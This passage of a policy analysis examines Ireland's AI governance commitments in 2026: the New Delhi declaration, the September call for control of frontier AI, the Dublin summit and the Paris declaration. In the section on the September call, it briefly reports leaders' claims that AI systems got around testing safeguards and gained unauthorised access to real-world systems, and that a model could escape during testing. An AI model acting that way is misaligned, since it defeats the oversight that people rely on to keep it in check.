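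Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure and digitalisation, was on a week-long trade mission to Delhi, Bangalore and Hyderabad. The Government of Ireland's *Minister Chambers commences first visit by Irish Minister to India* lists talks with two airlines about a direct route to Ireland, meetings with India's communications and trade ministers, and visits to companies including Stripe and Infosys, but does not mention the AI summit.

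Chambers did talk about AI when Indian journalists interviewed him on the sidelines. He welcomed India's emphasis on inclusion and said he shared Prime Minister Narendra Modi's aim of digitising public services, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). In NDTV's *AI, Trade, Trust*, he said the summit's focus on ethics, regulation and the Global South was close to Ireland's approach. Most of that interview was about the new EU–India trade agreement, investment and the safety of Indians living in Ireland.

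The Irish presence in New Delhi was therefore more about trade than about AI rules. Chambers's visit was commercial. Smyth's was mixed. She is also the minister for trade promotion, and the announcement of her trip to the summit cited the €16 billion in annual trade between Ireland and India. The event itself encouraged this focus on trade, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

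The ministers also had little left to negotiate when they arrived. EU member states had the text by 10 February, a week before Smyth's visit began, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). That text matches the final version except for the list of endorsers and a few grammar corrections. If Ireland influenced the wording, its officials must have done so earlier, and there seems to be no public record of what they asked for.

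### What Ireland endorsed in New Delhi

Ireland endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in its own name, as did the other 26 EU members. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced the EU's separate endorsement.

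The declaration covers seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the governments "take note of" a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, a network of scientific institutions or a set of principles for retraining workers. In diplomacy, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without adopting it, so Ireland's endorsement did not enrol it in any of these schemes.

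The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to endorse the one in Paris. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to an AFP report in Dawn. The US still opposed international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, as TIME reported.

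The two texts differ considerably on safety and on the subjects closest to it:

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A stated priority; the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety" | The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear; governments recognise the importance of security |
| Means | More work on transparency and on risks to reliable information | Industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, "appropriate policy frameworks" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
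| Bletchley Park and Seoul | Commended | Not mentioned |
| Human rights | Mentioned several times | Not mentioned |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Commitment reaffirmed | Not mentioned |

CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, described New Delhi as the culmination of the summits' gradual shift from restraint to growth. The declarations Ireland signed follow that shift. At Bletchley Park, it accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and that their developers had a particular responsibility for safety. The Paris text repeats neither point, although it builds on the earlier summits. In New Delhi, Ireland endorsed a text that drops the subject almost entirely. The companies' voluntary commitments announced alongside it covered collecting data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's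 *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

The missing reference to human rights is more awkward for Ireland, which had complained that early drafts of the international scientific report on AI safety neglected individual rights. Before the trip, Smyth also spoke of a digital future that "protects rights". But every other EU member accepted the same wording, and refusing a voluntary text would have gained Ireland little and annoyed the host of its trade mission.

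DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) describes the silence about the UN as particularly striking, because governments had designed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to be the UN's central venues for AI governance. Ireland remained committed to both after New Delhi, since the declaration did not withdraw what governments had reaffirmed in Paris.

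## What did Ireland do in autumn 2026 at the United Nations and the Dublin summit?

On 21 September 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, signed a call for independent testing of frontier AI models and for governments to consider a new international institution to oversee them. On 14 October his government hosted an AI summit in Dublin about European competitiveness. Ireland did not sign the Paris call, a more detailed safety declaration that a smaller group of governments and AI companies signed on 9 November.

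### The call for control of frontier AI

Norway and Finland launched the September call in New York during the week when world leaders gather for the UN General Assembly. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Either another country had joined by then or she counted Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed.

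The call is a statement by individual leaders, and others can join it. Its force is political, like that of the summit declarations. No UN body adopted it, but it is sometimes mistaken for an act of the UN. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026), for example, labels it a "UN resolution".

Only eight of the EU's 27 members were on the list of 21 September: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. That makes the call better evidence of an Irish position than the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi Declaration, which every EU member accepted. Ireland held the EU Council presidency at the time, but Martin can't have been speaking for the member states, because most of them were not on the list.

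### What the leaders asked for

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. The demand for outside evaluators goes further than the Bletchley Declaration did. The word "mandatory" is harder to interpret, because the leaders addressed their request to companies, and only a government can force an unwilling company to test. They did not say what should happen to a model that fails. Testing before release also covers only part of the danger they described, because an AI system could escape during the test itself.

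They want governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. Incident reporting is the part that Ireland could fail to carry out. If an AI system caused serious harm in an Irish hospital, someone in Ireland would have to decide that it counted as a serious incident and report it to someone abroad. The call does not define a serious incident, set a deadline or specify where to send reports.

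Ireland needs to do little new to meet these two requests. It has no frontier developer of its own, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

The third request goes further than any AI summit text Ireland had signed. The leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, convene states when models cross capability thresholds, and enable verification, which means checking that companies and governments do what they have promised.

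Ministers in Seoul said in a 2024 statement, which Ireland did not sign, that they planned to work out thresholds of roughly this kind. The September call contains no thresholds, so somebody would still have to agree on them. An institution with only the power to convene states could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. A government can also keep its promise to "explore" the idea just by discussing it. Still, Ireland has now put its name to the possibility of international verification, which no earlier summit text had required of it.

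### Who stayed out

Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build most of the leading models. An institution without them could write standards but would have few frontier developers to verify.

The United States had already rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. It also signed a bilateral declaration with India there, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Aletihad (2026). China's reasons are less clear. It had signed some of the earlier summit texts, so it has no general objection to joint statements on AI, but its absence from this one does not show which part it disliked. Britain may have preferred its own process. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that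 week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

By signing, Martin put Ireland behind exploring a role for an international body in controlling frontier AI, a role that the US government says it will not accept. This is compatible in principle with Niamh Smyth's wish in 2025 for European and American rules to converge, since a government can want both similar rules in the two markets and an international body.

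Smyth also talks about trust differently from American officials, who stress the cost of regulation. In *Shaping a connected, competitive, and trusted digital Ireland*, an article for the magazine *eolas*, she described her aim as AI that consumers and businesses can trust and that makes companies more productive. At the Tallinn Digital Summit in Estonia, she said Ireland wanted to be a global leader in "applied and trustworthy" AI, according to the Anglo Celt's *Harness AI* (2026). Leading in applied AI is a sensible ambition for a country that uses frontier models but does not build them. But neither statement addresses the possibility that frightened the leaders in September, that AI systems could escape their developers' control.

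### The Dublin summit and the government's case for it

The International AI Summit in Dublin was an event of Ireland's EU Council presidency, not part of the summit series that began at Bletchley Park. The Department of Enterprise organised it under the title "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The summit's three main themes, listed in the Irish presidency's *International AI Summit*, were the use of AI in particular industries, the infrastructure Europe needs, and "The AI Opportunity Ahead".

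The government argued for the event mainly on economic grounds. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026*, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, said the summit would show how AI could "supercharge" Irish and European competitiveness. Smyth called it a chance to put Irish start-ups and small firms in front of investors and global companies. Martin argued more broadly that Europe could lead the world in responsible AI by combining innovation with democratic values and public trust.

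Safety had a small place in this plan. The summit's website, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit*, lists "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage" among the strands that ran across the main themes, and agentic AI among the frontier developments to showcase. Martin had signed a warning about AI systems breaking into real-world systems only three weeks earlier.

### The Dublin Declaration

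The government used the summit to launch a start-up incubator, a cabinet subcommittee and the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. The declaration has six points of agreement, according to *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (Kitson, 2026). Smyth signed it for Ireland. *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* (Kitson, 2026), an opinion column on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, notes that Italy and Spain did not sign. Spain had signed the September call, so the two texts did not win support from all the same governments.

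The signatories promised to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep effective control of their data, knowledge and AI capabilities. The column criticises the declaration for not defining sovereignty or naming anyone Europe depends on. A government could therefore claim to have kept the promise by citing almost any contract with a European supplier, and nobody could show that it had done too little.

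Ireland's suppliers are fairly obvious. In a report for the Department of Enterprise, the consultancy KPMG counted 72 working data centre buildings in the country, with 88% of their computing capacity on nine very large sites. It named Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of companies that run such sites. The US CLOUD Act allows American authorities to compel these companies to hand over data they control, even if the server is in Dublin. KPMG left the risks of foreign ownership out of its analysis. Europe is building publicly supported "AI factories", which are centred on supercomputers, in countries such as Finland, Germany and Spain. Ireland is getting an "antenna" that complements them.

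The column concludes that Ireland cannot promise to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies while promoting itself as the best place in Europe for them. This is a fair criticism of the sovereignty pledge, although the column also acknowledges that the companies bring jobs and tax revenue and that relying on them has benefited Ireland so far. The pledge does not require Ireland to stop hosting data centres. Ireland could buy more European software and still welcome another Amazon data centre, but that would do very little about the dependence that the CLOUD Act creates.

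### Who was in the room

Liz Carolan, a fellow at the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press, attended the summit and wrote about it in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026). She described an agenda full of industry executives. She reports that Smyth introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Microsoft president Brad Smith. Mairead McGuinness, a former EU commissioner from Ireland, then asked executives from companies including Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. Several people there told Carolan that they saw the day as mostly a national branding exercise.

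Outside, protesters carried placards about AI's military uses and its effects on the environment and society. Some criticised the lack of independent or critical speakers. Delegates also had to pass a picket of public sector workers, who were striking in a separate dispute that closed schools across the country.

Carolan (2026) notes in *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* that no civil society organisation was on the agenda. The organisers added one trade union representative in the weeks before the event, after members of the Oireachtas used a committee hearing to challenge the minister in charge about the absence of workers. This suggests that parliamentary pressure had a limited effect, and that nobody had thought a union necessary when the government first planned the summit, even though workforce transformation was one of its topics.

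In a Dáil answer on 29 September to Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats deputy on that committee, the government said the summit was allocated €341,000 from the state's presidency budget. That is about €227 for each of the 1,500 expected delegates, which is modest for an international conference. The full cost was higher, because two other state agencies contributed amounts that the government did not disclose.

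The government launched a declaration on trustworthy and safe AI at an invitation-only event where the people most likely to dispute that AI was trustworthy or safe had almost no place on stage. This makes the criticism of the event stronger. A large industry presence was otherwise to be expected at an industry showcase, and the government had never hidden the competitiveness theme.

Ireland hosted another AI meeting on 13 November, when the leaders of the 27 EU countries met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI. António Costa, the president of the European Council, called the meeting and issued the agenda, so it is weaker evidence of Irish priorities. The first half was about competitiveness and European control of AI. The second was about risks, security and international cooperation on advanced AI, and October's summit had no comparable half for safety. Euronews' *EU leaders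 debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that the leaders were joined by Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

### The Paris call of November 2026

Four days before the EU leaders met, another group of countries endorsed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Ireland is on neither list, though the declaration remained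 open to new endorsements.

Ireland's absence from the Paris list of 10 November is weak evidence of reluctance. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call were also missing from it, including Germany, Denmark and Spain. France, Japan and Britain signed in November but had not joined the September call.

AI companies signed too, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta, which both have large operations in Ireland, did not. The Paris text builds explicitly on the September call and is much more detailed:

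| Subject | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, with independent evaluation | Safety standards throughout a model's life, under national authorities and with independent evaluation |
| Stopping a model | Not mentioned | Developers promise shutdown mechanisms, including for training and internal use |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Also early warnings and steps towards a common classification |
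| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments promise confidential channels through which people can raise concerns without retaliation |
| International body | Explore an institution for standards, verification and thresholds | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reporting would help |

The promise about shutdown applies before a model's release, a stage that the September call left out. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Some of the companies' promises leave them a lot of room to avoid doing more. For example, they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer can argue that what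 it already does is enough.

Signing would have committed Ireland to a few specific duties, and the one on whistleblower channels is the easiest to check. Large AI companies have employees in Dublin who could use such a channel. However, Ireland had already signed up to a text that was more ambitious on international institutions.

### Whether the September call and the Dublin agenda fit together

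The optimistic argument is that Ireland would have a lot to gain from more reliable AI models because it is a heavy user of models built in other countries. Microsoft estimated in a September 2026 report that 49.9% of working-age people in Ireland used AI, the third-highest share in the world, according to NewsIreland.EU. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in such rankings. Frontier developers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of testing, while an Irish bank or hospital could use the results without testing the models itself. If a serious failure put people off AI, Irish companies would suffer too.

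International rules could also address Martin's 2025 complaint that Europe risked falling behind if it alone regulated AI, because American and Chinese developers would have to meet the same standards as European ones. Not all of industry opposes such rules. Microsoft, whose president gave the keynote in Dublin, signed the Paris declaration less than a month later, when Ireland had not yet signed it.

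The counterargument is that safety and competitiveness seem compatible only until a government has to choose between them. A mandatory test may delay a model's release, and it is of little use if every model passes. Irish companies would then have to wait for the newest tools. The American companies that are so important to Ireland's economy could also press it to oppose strict rules, with support from the US government, which rejects global controls.

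Ireland's work in the EU already tends towards lighter regulation. Simplifying rules is central to its presidency programme, which includes the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends parts of the AI Act and of EU data protection law. Carolan reports that critics think the package favours business and weakens human rights protections. The omnibus does not by itself contradict the September call, because a government can cut paperwork for ordinary uses of AI and still want strict tests for a few frontier models. But it means officials spend their time negotiating simplification, while the international institution has no comparable place in the presidency's work.

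Europe's pursuit of AI sovereignty adds a further difficulty. EU leaders want Europe to become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI, but their plan for seven very large AI data centres, called "gigafactories", has stalled in a dispute over the EU's next long-term budget, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Europe catches up, it will have more frontier developers of its own to protect, and strict testing will no longer fall mostly on foreign companies.

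The two agendas fit together reasonably well for Ireland, which currently has many users of frontier AI and no developer. The weak point is political will. Signing the call required almost nothing of Ireland, and the government could easily have promoted it to the 1,500 officials, executives and investors at the Dublin summit, but it chose adoption, infrastructure and opportunity as its main themes. Supporting a specific threshold, or a test that could hold back an American company's model, would be a much harder decision than signing the call or hosting the summit.
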